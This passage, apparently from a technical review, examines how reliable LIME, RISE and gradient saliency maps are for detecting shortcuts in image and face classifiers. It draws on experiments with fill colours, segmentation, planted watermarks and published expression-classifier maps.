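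They then tested how this affects LIME by making maps with eight different fill colours and comparing the top-ranked regions for each of the 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the regions agreed little better than randomly chosen ones, so the map depended largely on an arbitrary choice of colour. The maps for ViT-S agreed perfectly, but only because its patches were dropped instead of being filled with a colour.

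In another test, they removed the top-ranked regions of a LIME map and counted how many answers changed. Removing the regions a network uses should change its answers sooner than removing others. ResNet-50's own maps did no better than random maps or maps made for ViT-S. For ViT-S, its own maps did best, followed by those of an identical network trained from a different random start. This test also relied on blacked-out patches, which weakens the ResNet-50 result as evidence against LIME. If black patches change the network's answer wherever they are, the test could not distinguish even a perfect map from a random one.

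Retraining largely solved the problem. When Jain and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on pictures with half of the patches blacked out, its predictions became much more stable and its LIME maps did best in the removal test. This helps developers who can choose how to train their network, but it is less useful to an auditor, because the retrained network is a different model and may not have the original's shortcuts.

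Transformers can also suffer from this bias. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) blacked out patches of brain scans and found that a vision transformer's answers shifted towards "healthy" even when the tumour was still visible. Jain and colleagues avoided the bias by dropping patches, which requires access to the network's internals. Ordinary LIME and RISE only send altered pictures to the classifier, so they don't have this protection, and the bias can affect a transformer that classifies faces.

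Missingness bias may be harder to notice in a face classifier than in an ImageNet network. If an ImageNet network labels a partly masked photograph of a dog "crossword puzzle", the answer is obviously wrong. An expression classifier can only answer with an expression, so half-covered faces would instead produce more answers of "surprise" or "neutral", which look ordinary. An auditor can check for this by comparing how often the classifier gives each answer on masked and unmasked photographs. Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by the difference between these frequencies.

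A shift in the scores can damage a map in two ways. If nearly all the masked copies score close to 0 for the original answer, their scores hardly vary and the map is mostly noise. If the shift depends on where the mask falls, the map shows importance unrelated to the original content. An equal shift for every copy would not affect LIME's map, because the constant $w_0$ absorbs it.

A black patch on the chin illustrates the second kind of damage. Masking normally cannot show the effect of a cue that is absent from the photograph, such as a beard on a bare chin, but the network might respond to a black patch as if it were a beard. If a hair-colour classifier associates beards with "not blond", covering a woman's bare chin could lower her score for "blond". LIME would then mark the chin as evidence that she is blond. The map would result from a real shortcut but suggest the wrong explanation,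 because the classifier is reacting to the apparent beard and may make no use of the bare chin. Petsiuk and colleagues give a similar warning about their tests of RISE, in which an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background might pass for a balloon. They found that a blurred background causes less trouble than a plain one because it adds no sharp edges.

The opposite error occurs when the fill is too similar to what it covers. For a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of pixel values, Garreau and Mardaoui show that the LIME weight of superpixel $j$ is

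$$w_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u \,(\xi_u - \bar{\xi}_u),$$

where $J_j$ is the set of pixels in the superpixel, $\lambda_u$ is how much the classifier relies on pixel $u$, $\xi_u$ is the pixel's value in the photograph, and $\bar{\xi}_u$ is the fill value. If the fill matches the original, the weight is zero however much the classifier relies on those pixels. They confirmed this on a handwritten digit with black fill, where a superpixel that was already black got a weight of zero although the classifier relied heavily on that part of the picture.

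LIME's default fill covers a region with its average colour, so blond hair stays blond when covered. A hair-colour classifier that correctly relied only on the colour of the hair would give nearly the same score with the hair covered. LIME would then give the hair almost no weight, and the map could wrongly suggest that the classifier ignored it. The same fill does remove the shape of the lips or eyes. Black fill would solve the problem for blond hair but cause the same one for black hair.

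One repair is to make the masked copies look more natural. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) proposes LIME-G, which fills the covered superpixels with realistic content from an image generator. But a generator that fills in a woman's mouth will probably draw another woman's mouth, so the cue to her gender remains. Sridhar and colleagues instead correct the classifier's output, fitting a linear adjustment to its scores so that its answers on masked pictures match its answers on the originals as closely as possible. On the brain scans, this improved both LIME and SHAP explanations, judged by whether the top-ranked regions were enough to preserve the prediction.

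The adjustment takes little computation and needs no access to the network's internals, but it uses only the scores. If a patch on the chin and a patch on the forehead produce the same scores, they get the same correction, even if the chin patch looked like a beard and the forehead patch was harmless. The adjustment can correct a general drift towards one answer but not a reaction to a mask in a particular place. For a face, it would be sensible to repeat the map with several fills, such as black, average colour and blur, and to be suspicious of any region that is important with only one of them.

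### How the segments change a LIME map

LIME's map also depends on how the software divides the picture into superpixels. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) compared several segmentation algorithms on biological images and concluded that LIME's default, quickshift, was less suitable than the alternatives, most of which marked fewer irrelevant areas. The paper also found that the best choice depends on the task, because an algorithm that makes small, even superpixels may do badly when the important areas are large and irregular.

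Stronger evidence comes from a test on a classifier with a known shortcut. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 to sort scanned pages into 16 types, such as letters and invoices. Many of the pages carry identification codes specific to one type, and earlier research had found that networks often rely on these codes. The team ran LIME with black fill on invoices, budgets and forms, dividing the page in different ways. One way used text-recognition software to draw a box around each piece of text.

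They compared the divisions on four measures. Consistency is the rank correlation between repeated runs on the same page. Fit is the share of the variation in the classifier's scores that LIME's linear model explains. The insertion score is high if the classifier's score rises quickly as the top-ranked regions are added back to a blank page. The deletion score is low if the classifier's score falls quickly as those regions are removed.

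| Segments | Consistency | Fit | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Plain grid, 4 by 4 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |

The text boxes did best on every measure except consistency, where the plain grid was slightly ahead. But the grid had the worst deletion score of the four, so a map can be almost perfectly repeatable without being the most faithful. Part of the difference in consistency comes from the number of segments. With more segments, LIME needs more masked copies to estimate their weights, and its maps vary more from run to run.

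Whether the shortcut was visible also depended on the segments. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 pages in detail, and on 15 of them LIME with text boxes ranked the identification code as the most important region. With SLIC superpixels, the code was among the top five regions on only 5 of those 15 pages. A user who saw only the usual top five would have missed it on the other 10, where its average rank was about 39 and on one page it was 71st. Telnoff and colleagues attributed this to superpixels that merged the small code with the paper around it.

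The comparison is somewhat one-sided because they chose the 15 pages based on the text-box results and do not report how many pages showed the code under SLIC but not under text boxes. Still, the better insertion and deletion scores support their interpretation, as does the earlier finding that networks trained on these pages lose accuracy when the codes are obscured.

Superpixels are less of a problem for faces than for printed pages, since lips, eyes and hair often differ in colour from the skin around them. A larger superpixel could still absorb small cues such as an earring, a logo on a collar or a thin moustache. The facial equivalent of a text box would be a segment drawn around each feature. *LIMEcraft* offers a tool for this. The user draws or uploads an outline of an area, and the tool divides the inside and outside separately so that no superpixel crosses the line.

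Hand-drawn segments work well for confirming a suspected shortcut because they let the auditor test the mouth, for example, as a whole instead of in whatever patches the algorithm produces. They are less useful for discovering an unknown shortcut, since nobody will outline a cue they have not thought of. They also cannot separate two cues in the same place.

### Equally accurate classifiers with different maps

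Two networks that do the same job equally well may work in different ways, in which case their maps should differ. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, studied this with networks that predict how authentic people find a picture, using 1,367 AI-generated pictures that 25 people had rated. They kept the weights of six existing image networks fixed and trained a small add-on to each one to predict the average rating. They repeated the training ten times for each network and made maps with Grad-CAM, LIME and a method that covers small squares at every position in the picture.

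Maps from different training runs of the same network were fairly similar. The average correlation between the LIME maps of two runs was between 0.76 and 0.88, depending on the network. Agreement between different networks was much weaker. Grad-CAM maps correlated moderately at best, LIME maps generally correlated weakly, and maps made by covering small squares had almost no correlation, except between the closely related networks VGG16 and VGG19. Maps disagreed even when networks were similarly accurate, as with Barlow Twins and DenseNet161, whose predictions had correlations of 0.62 and 0.63 with the ratings.

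The stability within each network suggests that random sampling is not the main reason for the disagreement. The setup somewhat favored stability, though, because all ten versions of a network shared the same frozen weights and differed only in the add-on. Ten face classifiers trained from scratch might agree less.

Some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences in what the networks use. People's ratings of authenticity were closely related to their ratings of picture quality, so a network could predict authenticity ratings by measuring quality. VGG16 appears to have done this. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.54 with the authenticity ratings, but this fell to 0.01 after Re Depaolini and Hasson controlled for quality. EfficientNetB3's correlation was slightly lower, at 0.50, but fell only to 0.20, so accuracy alone did not reveal VGG16's apparent reliance on quality.

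None of these pictures was chosen to test face classifiers, but the lesson seems to apply to auditing them. If a map of one smile classifier shows no reliance on spurious regions, that is poor evidence about another classifier with the same accuracy, even if both were trained on the same photographs. When a company replaces the network in its product, it should discard the old maps. Developers can also deliberately build a biased classifier whose maps show no sign of the bias.

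The disagreement could also come partly from LIME itself. Its linear model explained only about 43% to 60% of the variation in the networks' scores, so Re Depaolini and Hasson advise caution in interpreting the maps. When they combined all 60 trained versions into one predictor, LIME's fit rose to between 60% and 70%, but its maps still had a correlation of only 0.5 to 0.6 with those made by covering small squares. Both methods were applied to the same predictor, so either at least one of the maps misrepresented how it responds to its input, or the two maps measured different things.

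## Experiments with shortcuts planted in the training data

If LIME marks the mouth on a photograph of a blond woman, an auditor cannot tell whether the map is correct, because nobody knows which parts of the photograph the classifier uses. To create a case where this is known, researchers plant a shortcut. They add an artificial cue, such as a watermark, to the training images of one class and train a network on the altered images. They then confirm that the network's predictions depend on the cue by adding it to new images or removing it. Because they know which pixels hold the cue, they can score any map by how well it marks them.

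The main experiments of this kind used X-rays, computer-drawn shapes, and photographs of animals and cars, but none used faces. Three tested LIME and none tested RISE, so most of the results are for gradient methods, Grad-CAM or LRP. The planted cues also differ from most facial shortcuts. A white square in a corner is compact and looks the same in every image, whereas the cues to gender in a face are spread over several features and vary from person to person. A method that finds the square may therefore still miss the facial cues, and if it misses the square, it will probably miss them too.

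### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs, using pictures in which they had placed every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. Given the backgrounds without any animals, the network still classified sky as "bird" and bamboo as "dog" 97% of the time.

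They made maps with 15 methods, including LIME, and compared each map with two reference masks. The plain mask spreads all the importance evenly over the background and gives none to the animal. The weighted mask also leaves out the animal, but it gives each background pixel the importance it had in a map of the background alone. This mask is more lenient, since a network need not use every patch of sky equally. They measured the match with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which scores how alike two images look and equals 1 for identical images.

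Over 190 pictures, LIME's maps had an average similarity of 0.59 to the plain mask and 0.88 to the weighted one. By a rule of thumb that Adebayo and colleagues gave later, scores of 0.5 to 0.7 are moderate and scores above 0.75 are high. Most of the other methods scored about the same, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps identify a shortcut in the background.

But the scores depend heavily on the choice of mask. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the picture, scored best against the weighted mask (0.98) and nearly worst against the plain one (0.075). A map can also match the weighted mask well just by staying nearly the same with or without the dog. A method that traced the bamboo stems would do this even if the network ignored the bamboo, so LIME's 0.88 is weaker evidence than it seems.

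A more basic objection is that the network may use both the dog and the background. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained a network on the same pictures and found that it was highly accurate on the backgrounds alone, on the animals alone, and on both together, much like the either-or classifier for which the mouth or the eyes were enough. A test on empty backgrounds proves that the background is sufficient, but not that the network ignores the dog. If the network uses both, a correct LIME map should mark both, but the plain mask would count the importance on the dog as an error, so LIME's 0.59 could be too low.

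Zhou and colleagues point out a second loophole. A map that marks everything except the dog also traces the dog's outline, and the network might be using that outline to identify the dog.

Neither objection overturns the main result, since the network clearly could use the background and the maps did mark it. But because of these objections, nobody knows what score a perfectly faithful map would have received. The same problem would arise with CelebA, where an auditor might show that a hair-colour classifier can answer from the lower half of the face alone but still not know what share of the importance a faithful map should give to the hair.

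### Forcing the network to use the cue

Zhou and colleagues designed their training data so that only the planted cue could predict the label. They collected photographs of bird species that are easy to confuse and relabelled each photograph at random, so that the birds no longer predicted the label. They then added a cue to every photograph labelled "positive" and to none of the others. A network that ignores the cue can only guess. A network that gets 95% of 200 test photographs right must be using the cue, because the odds of doing that by luck are far below one in a trillion.

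They scored each map by its attribution percentage, the share of all the importance that falls on the region where the cue can appear:

$$\text{Attr\%} = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D} |s_i|}.$$

$F$ is the set of pixels in that region, $D$ is the number of pixels in the image, and $s_i$ is the map's value at pixel $i$. Since nothing outside the region helps to predict the label, a faithful map should score close to 100%, however small the region is. A random map would score the percentage of the image that the region covers.

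The five cues were a blur around the edge of the picture, a dimmed centre, a vertical stripe with shifted colours, a stripe of random noise, and a text watermark. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, each with one cue and one pair of species, and kept the 70% that passed 95% accuracy. They made maps with LIME, Grad-CAM, plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the picture) and a gradient-based version of SHAP.

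No method consistently placed close to 100% of the importance inside the cue's region. SHAP did best, averaging 69% where the region covered 40% of the image. A pixel inside the region received about 3.3 times as much importance as one outside it, but almost a third of the total still went to pixels that told the network nothing about the label. Results also varied a lot from cue to cue. Zhou and colleagues chart LIME's results without stating an average, but they rank it below SHAP. They ran the standard LIME software with its default quickshift segments.

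This measure is strict on LIME because it adds up the noise from every superpixel. Suppose a photograph has 50 superpixels of equal size, the one with the cue gets a weight of 0.5, and sampling noise gives each of the other 49 a weight of plus or minus 0.01. The absolute values of the noise add up to 0.49, so the attribution percentage is only about 50%, although the cue's weight is 50 times as large as any other. A person would spot the cue on that map immediately, so a low percentage shows that a map is imprecise, but not that its reader would miss the shortcut.

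It is more worrying that the maps did not track how much a network relied on the cue. Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment but kept each original label with probability $r$, from 0.5 (random labels) up to 1 (all labels kept), so that the birds became informative again. They worked out how much credit the cue should get by averaging the accuracy it adds in two situations. If the network starts with nothing, the cue raises its accuracy from 0.5 to 1. If it already has the rest of the picture, the cue raises its accuracy from at most $r$ to 1. The average gain is at least $\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5 - r)$. By the same reasoning, the rest of the picture adds at most $\tfrac{1}{2}(r - 0.5)$. The two gains sum to 0.5, so

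$$\text{cue's share of the credit} \ge 1.5 - r.$$

The cue should receive all of the attribution when the labels are random, at least 80% when $r$ is 0.7, and at least half even when every label is kept. Its share may fall as $r$ rises, and SHAP's maps clearly showed this trend for watermarks. Plain gradients stayed within the expected range only on photographs that contained the watermark. No method showed the trend for the other four cues.

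They also made maps at several stages of training. When labels are random, a network can only become more accurate by relying more on the cue, so the attribution percentage should rise with accuracy. It rose consistently only for SHAP with watermarks. So if a developer retrains a face classifier to rely less on the mouth, whether the mouth fades on the map may be a poor measure of progress.

LIME has done better in tests with backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker trains into a network so that any picture with a small trigger patch gets the answer the attacker chose. *What Do You See?* (2020) compared LIME with six other methods on networks with backdoors. One measure was whether repairing the region a method had marked would undo the trigger's effect. LIME scored highest here, especially with small triggers. Plain gradient maps missed parts of larger triggers, so the wrong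 answer persisted after the repair.

Triggers are close to an ideal case for LIME. A trigger determines the classifier's output regardless of what else is in the picture, and it has sharp edges, so a superpixel can fit it closely. Three of the five cues in the bird experiment were blurs, dimming or colour shifts over large areas, which superpixels are less likely to isolate. Earrings or glasses are more like triggers than the shape of a jaw is.

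Zhou and colleagues recommend testing the chosen method before using its maps to examine a real model, by training a network that must use a known cue and checking that the method marks that cue. For faces, an auditor could assign the labels "blond" and "not blond" at random and add bright lipstick to every face labelled "blond". If LIME failed to mark the lips for a network trained on those pictures, an unmarked mouth on the real classifier's map would be very weak evidence that the classifier ignores the mouth.

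### Networks that use the cue and networks that ignore it

Adebayo and colleagues (2022) trained networks with and without a planted shortcut so that they could measure false alarms as well as detections. The networks estimated a child's age group from a hand X-ray, graded arthritis from a knee X-ray, or identified ten breeds of dog. The shortcuts were a small hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background, each added only to the training images of one class.

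To sort the networks, they defined a spurious score. If the cue goes with class $j$, the score is

$$P\big(\text{answer is } j \text{ with the cue added} \;\big|\; \text{answer is not } j \text{ without it}\big).$$

A score of 0.9 means that adding the cue changes 90% of the network's non-$j$ answers to $j$. A network counted as relying on the cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores were below 0.1 for every class and all three cues. The comparison excluded networks in between, which rely on the cue only partly and may be the most common kind among real face classifiers.

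The spurious score can be computed without a saliency map. An auditor who suspects a particular cue and can add it to an image can test directly whether the network responds to it. Zhou and colleagues make the same point about comparing images with and without a known artefact. A saliency map is most useful when the auditor has no particular cue in mind, or when the cue is hard to add or remove cleanly.

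Each cell below gives the average SSIM in the tag experiments for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dogs, in that order. The "tag-only map" marks only the tag, which is the ideal map for a network that relies on it. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
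|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut: relying network and tag-only map, tag in image | 0.65 / 0.51 / 0.71 | 0.66 / 0.49 / 0.76 | 0.67 / 0.47 / 0.79 | 0.81 / 0.76 / 0.88 |
| Unknown shortcut: relying and normal networks, no tag in image | 0.37 / 0.32 / 0.42 | 0.39 / 0.33 / 0.41 | 0.35 / 0.35 / 0.39 | 0.75 / 0.66 / 0.64 |
| False alarm: relying and normal networks, tag in image | 0.51 / 0.46 / 0.59 | 0.55 / 0.47 / 0.64 | 0.53 / 0.45 / 0.68 | 0.68 / 0.69 / 0.73 |
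| False alarm: normal network and tag-only map, tag in image | 0.56 / 0.42 / 0.76 | 0.53 / 0.48 / 0.73 | 0.46 / 0.41 / 0.77 | 0.61 / 0.63 / 0.81 |

The maps match the tag-only map almost as well for networks that ignore the tag (bottom row) as for networks that rely on it (top row). Averaged over all twelve combinations, the match is 0.60 for the former and 0.68 for the latter. For plain gradients on dogs, the normal networks match the tag-only map better (0.76) than the networks that rely on the tag (0.71), so an auditor who saw the tag marked on one of those maps would have learned almost nothing about the network. Adebayo and colleagues find the top row encouraging because, when the tag is in the image and the network relies on it, the maps resemble the ideal map at least moderately in most cases.

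SSIM may exaggerate the problem, because two mostly dark maps look somewhat alike even when their bright spots don't coincide. Directly measuring how much importance fell on the tag might have separated the two kinds of network better.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, used a measure of that kind and still found many false alarms. They trained networks to tell 4,800 cats from 4,800 dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it did not help tell them apart. The third had no watermarks. The networks trained under the first condition used the watermark as a shortcut. Their chance of scoring a random dog above a random cat fell from 92% to 79% when they were tested on images where the watermark was uninformative.

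They then added the watermark to test images and made maps with five methods: two forms of LRP, integrated gradients, a gradient version of SHAP, and deconvolution, an older method related to guided backpropagation. For each map, they divided the average importance inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. The watermark's presence in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio, while whether it had been informative in training explained at most 3%. Maps for networks trained without watermarks still marked it clearly, and a simple edge-detecting filter, which doesn't use a network, produced similar pictures.

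This casts doubt on one of the best-known successes of saliency maps, in which LRP showed that a network recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. Clark and colleagues used the same LRP settings as that study. The horse network may well have relied on the watermark, but the map would probably have highlighted it even if the network had not.

Some of the importance assigned to the watermark was justified. The score of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 90% to 87% when half of the test images had them, so the watermark did affect these networks slightly. A network trained on uninformative watermarks may also need to detect them to make out the animal underneath. But these effects are much too small to explain why the maps of all three kinds of network looked so similar.

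LIME and RISE should be less prone to this error. If a network ignores a watermark, hiding the watermark leaves the score unchanged, so LIME gives it a weight near zero no matter how conspicuous it is. Integrated gradients multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from a baseline, so a bright mark gets a large multiplier when the baseline is black. Clark and colleagues found that the watermark received much less importance when they reversed the coding so that bright pixels had small values. Masking can also cause false alarms, since the network may react to the mask itself, but that should happen at watermarked and unmarked places alike. This expectation is theoretical, and confirming it would require an experiment with LIME maps of both kinds of network.

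Gradient methods do not always raise false alarms either. Birchfield (2026) demonstrates this in *Introduction to Computer Vision* with small photographs of cats and cars. He trained one network on ordinary photographs and another on photographs in which every car image had a white 5-by-5-pixel square in its top left corner.

| Network | Accuracy without the square | Accuracy with the square |
|---|---|---|
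| Trained on ordinary photographs | 86.5% | 83.5% |
| Trained with the square on cars | 63.0% | 98.0% |

Birchfield then counted how often the highest point of each map fell inside the square. On test images with the square, this happened for 96% of the gradient maps and 100% of the Grad-CAM maps of the network that used the shortcut. It never happened for the ordinary network with either method. These results are compatible with those of Clark and colleagues, because a mark can attract more importance than it deserves without containing the highest point. They suggest that an auditor should check whether the suspected region is the strongest on the map instead of whether it lights up. But the demonstration used only one network of each kind and a shortcut that overwhelmed everything else.

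### When the photograph does not contain the cue

In the experiments so far, the cue was always present in the photograph that the map explains. The results are consistent in this easy case: if a network relies heavily on a compact, conspicuous mark, most maps of images with the mark will show it. But an auditor who does not suspect the mark may never look at such an image, or may look only at its map for a class that the mark does not support.

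Zhou and colleagues found that maps often revealed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Their networks had to answer "negative" whenever the watermark was missing, so a faithful map of an unmarked photograph should mark the empty place where the watermark would have been. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the networks learn to search for the watermark and answer "negative" by default if they don't find it. Covering parts of an unmarked photograph neither removes nor adds a watermark, so the score stays the same whichever superpixels LIME hides. The true weights are therefore all zero, and the map contains only noise. Explaining the opposite answer doesn't help, because its weights are also zero.

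The standard display makes this worse, because it still marks its usual five superpixels. Suppose a classifier labels people "male" if they have a beard and "female" otherwise. It would mislabel a photograph of a clean-shaven man as "female", and LIME might mark a cheek, an ear and some of the background. Nothing on the map would suggest that the label was based on the missing beard.

Experiments with Grad-CAM have given conflicting results on whether its heatmaps mark the place where a missing cue would have been. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a network to tell sheep from cows, with a red square in the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. On one such image, Grad-CAM mainly marked the sheep, which gives no hint that the missing square caused the error.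 But on Birchfield's photographs without the white square, the Grad-CAM map peaked in the empty corner for 92% of the images, and the gradient map did so for 56%.

The difference may come from the networks. Bacha and George started from a network already trained to recognise animals on a large collection of photographs, so it could use many features besides the square. Birchfield trained a small network from scratch on 300 images per class, and it seems to have learned little except to detect the cue in the corner. A single sheep is also weak evidence compared with a count over a whole test set. In both cases the cue was always in the same place, so a network could learn to rely on that location, whereas earrings and beards move with the head.

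Grad-CAM can show a response to an empty corner because it reads the network's internal activations. LIME and RISE measure how the score changes when the corner is covered, and a grey or black patch there would not look like the white square. Covering the corner of an ordinary photograph with white might accidentally add something close to the planted cue, which would make the score for "car" jump. An auditor who suspected a cue could do this deliberately, but that would test the cue directly and make the rest of the map unnecessary.

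Bacha and George traced the mistake back to the training data. They found the training images that most influenced how the network treated the misclassified sheep, then mapped which pixels of those images the influence came from. The most influential images were sheep with the red square, and the maps marked the square. An auditor who has the training photographs could similarly run LIME on them instead of on new photographs, since any shortcut the network learned must appear in some of them.

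Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the unknown-shortcut row of the tag results that the maps would not alert a user to a shortcut that isn't in the picture, because the two kinds of network produce similar maps. Only guided backpropagation, with similarity values from 0.64 to 0.75, clearly fits this conclusion. Nine of the twelve values lie between 0.32 and 0.42, and their guide classes 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so the maps of the two kinds of network looked rather different.

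Their conclusion may still be correct, because a difference between two maps helps only someone who can interpret it. A user usually has just one network, without a normal one to compare it with. Even with both, the user could not assume that a difference was due to a shortcut, since networks that perform equally well can have different maps. Judging the tag's effect requires knowing how similar the maps of two normal networks are. If their similarity were also about 0.35, the tag would have had no visible effect on the maps, but if it were 0.8, the effect would be large and a user might learn to recognise it. Without that comparison, these nine values do not settle the question.

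*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* replaces the similarity score with a direct test of whether the maps reveal a network's reliance on a cue. For each of three cues (a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image), the team trained 100 networks that relied on the cue and 100 that did not. They made maps with integrated gradients and used those from 70 networks of each kind to train a second classifier, which predicted from a map whether the network relied on the cue. They then tested this classifier on maps from the remaining 30 networks of each kind, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

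The images were simple computer-drawn shapes. On dSprites, the plainer of the two datasets, the detector was right for 72% to 83% of the maps overall, depending on the cue. For images without the cue, its accuracy was 84% to 90% if they belonged to the class paired with the cue and 59% to 69% if they belonged to other classes. On 3dshapes, it was right at least 98% of the time in every case. The maps therefore change when a network learns a shortcut, even for images that lack the cue and belong to other classes.

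The paper also tested the SSIM measures on artificial maps whose quality was known in advance. Ideal maps, drawn to show exactly what each network used, scored 0.991 on the unknown-shortcut measure, which should mean that they were useless for detecting the shortcut. Yet the detector found the shortcut with 94% accuracy on images of the affected class without the cue. Maps of pure noise scored almost the same, 0.996, whereas Adebayo and colleagues found an SSIM close to zero for two random images. The scale evidently depends on how the maps are prepared, so a rule such as "below 0.4 is weak" may not apply to other experiments.

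This reply offers only a limited defense of saliency maps. The detector was trained on 140 networks labeled by whether they relied on the cue, so the shortcut was unknown only in the sense that some of the test images lacked it. To train such a detector, an auditor would already need a list of suspected shortcuts. The paper also says that people often cannot see the differences the detector uses. For 3dshapes images from unaffected classes, the maps gave no obvious sign of a shortcut, yet the detector was almost perfect.

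The two papers agree that a person looking at maps of images without the cue will probably not notice the shortcut, and the user study by Adebayo and colleagues supports this. The two papers disagree about whether the maps lack the information or people cannot extract it. Neither tested LIME, whose maps could contain less hidden information than a gradient map because LIME reduces the whole picture to a few dozen weights.

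### Cues without edges

The maps were much less similar to the ideal map when the cue was a blurred background than when it was the tag, even when the blur was in the image and the network relied on it. Similarity was between 0.13 and 0.35 for the blur across all four methods and three tasks, compared with 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods they tested cannot reliably reveal this cue even to someone who is looking for it.

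Zhou and colleagues reached a similar result by varying how visible their cues were. For the watermark, they varied the text size from 7 to 15 pixels but did not change the region where it could appear. Every network still needed the cue to be accurate, so the attribution percentage should not have depended on text size. SHAP did better with larger text. The other methods showed no consistent trend, and none was reliable on the faint cues, which a person is most likely to overlook without a map.

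LIME has a specific weakness here because a superpixel can only isolate a cue that has a boundary. In a side experiment for a different explanation method, Adebayo and colleagues ran several segmentation algorithms on their images. The algorithms separated the hospital tag from its surroundings in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

LIME's default fill could also hide a classifier's reliance on background blur, because a blurred wall already looks much like a patch of its average colour. If the classifier had learned to associate blurred backgrounds with one class, perhaps because that class contained more professional portraits, filling the background with its average colour might hardly change the score. Black fill would remove the blur along with everything else about the background, so the map could show at most that the background mattered. To test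 whether the blur was responsible, the auditor would have to sharpen or blur the background and leave the rest of the photograph unchanged.

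## Published maps of expression, pain and other face classifiers

Several teams have published LIME maps of real face classifiers, and one of them has also published RISE maps. None of them planted a cue, so nobody knows, independently of the maps, what the networks use. The studies are therefore best read as case reports. They show what the maps look like in practice and what researchers conclude from them, but not how often the maps are right.

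### LIME and RISE on the same networks

Ramis and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary expression classifiers would work in a social robot for people with intellectual disabilities. They trained two networks, AlexNet and VGG19, on five face databases to distinguish happy, sad and angry expressions, and tested them on two other datasets, FE-Test and MuDERI. FE-Test contains everyday photographs of people without intellectual disabilities. MuDERI contains videos of 12 people with intellectual disabilities reacting to pleasant and unpleasant material, with expressions labelled by five caregivers.

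| | AlexNet | VGG19 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on FE-Test | 86% | 89% |
| Accuracy on MuDERI | 46% | 19% |
| Main regions for "happy" | Mouth | Mouth |
| Main regions for "sad" | Mouth and nose | Eyes |
| Main regions for "angry" | Around the eyes, forehead | Mouth, eyes, forehead |

The regions come from 24 averaged maps, one for each combination of network, method, collection and expression. Each network's maps looked much the same for both groups, although its accuracy was far lower on MuDERI. Ramis and colleagues concluded that people with intellectual disabilities must show these expressions differently, because the networks used the same regions and still misclassified the expressions.

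The maps alone cannot support that conclusion, because they show which regions affect a network's output but not what features it detects there. VGG19 labelled 85% of the MuDERI images "angry". Only 19% of all its labels were correct, so at least three quarters of its "angry" labels were wrong. A map that highlights the mouth, eyes and forehead looks equally sensible whether the network has correctly labelled a scowl "angry" or wrongly given a smile that label.

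The team's choice of faces may also have made the maps more alike. They averaged maps of "positives", which in another study by the same group means faces the network assigned the label in question. If VGG19 classifies faces as angry based on a certain pattern around the eyes, every face it classifies as angry will have that pattern, in either group. The two groups' maps would then match even if the network rarely detected the pattern on people who were actually angry.

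A follow-up with twelve networks suggests other reasons for the drop in accuracy. Gaya-Morey and colleagues again found that most networks scored about 90% on FE-Test, while all scored below 55% on MuDERI. But when they trained networks on some of the people in MuDERI and tested them on the others, almost all still scored below 50%. Accuracy rose considerably when the training set included other clips of the same people. Each person may have their own way of showing an expression, as the team believes, but the recordings may also be difficult, because some participants did not face the camera and some cameras were too high. A network trained on other clips of a person may have learned that person's camera angle as well as their expressions.

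The LIME maps in the follow-up depended much more on the training photographs than on the test photographs. Networks trained on MuDERI had erratic maps that marked less intuitive regions and varied more between networks. These networks might have used shortcuts, since a network trained on only 12 people can learn to recognise the person or the room instead of the expression. The maps might also be erratic because the networks were poorly trained. The study could not distinguish between these explanations.

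Three choices by Ramis and colleagues limit what their maps could have revealed. They cropped each picture to the face before training, so the networks had little background to use, and the maps are not evidence about similar networks trained on whole photographs. Their LIME maps left out negative weights, so glasses that counted against "happy" would not appear. They also averaged the maps, which would dilute any cue that appeared on only a few faces, except in MuDERI, where one person's peculiarities could make up a large part of the average.

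### What agreement between LIME and RISE proves

Ramis and colleagues saw few differences between the LIME and RISE maps and took this as a sign that the explanations were highly reliable. But the two methods are too similar for their agreement to be independent confirmation. If both used the same regions, the same fill and equally weighted copies, their rescaled maps would be identical, as in the smile example, however misleading they were. This would be true for any classifier, including one that reacts to the masks themselves.

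In practice the methods were somewhat less alike, because LIME used superpixels and black fill while RISE used a grid and grey fill. Their agreement is therefore some evidence that the maps did not depend on the fill colour or on where the superpixel borders fell. By contrast, Jain and colleagues found that changing the fill colour could change a LIME map almost completely, and Re Depaolini and Hasson showed that masking methods can produce different maps of the same predictor.

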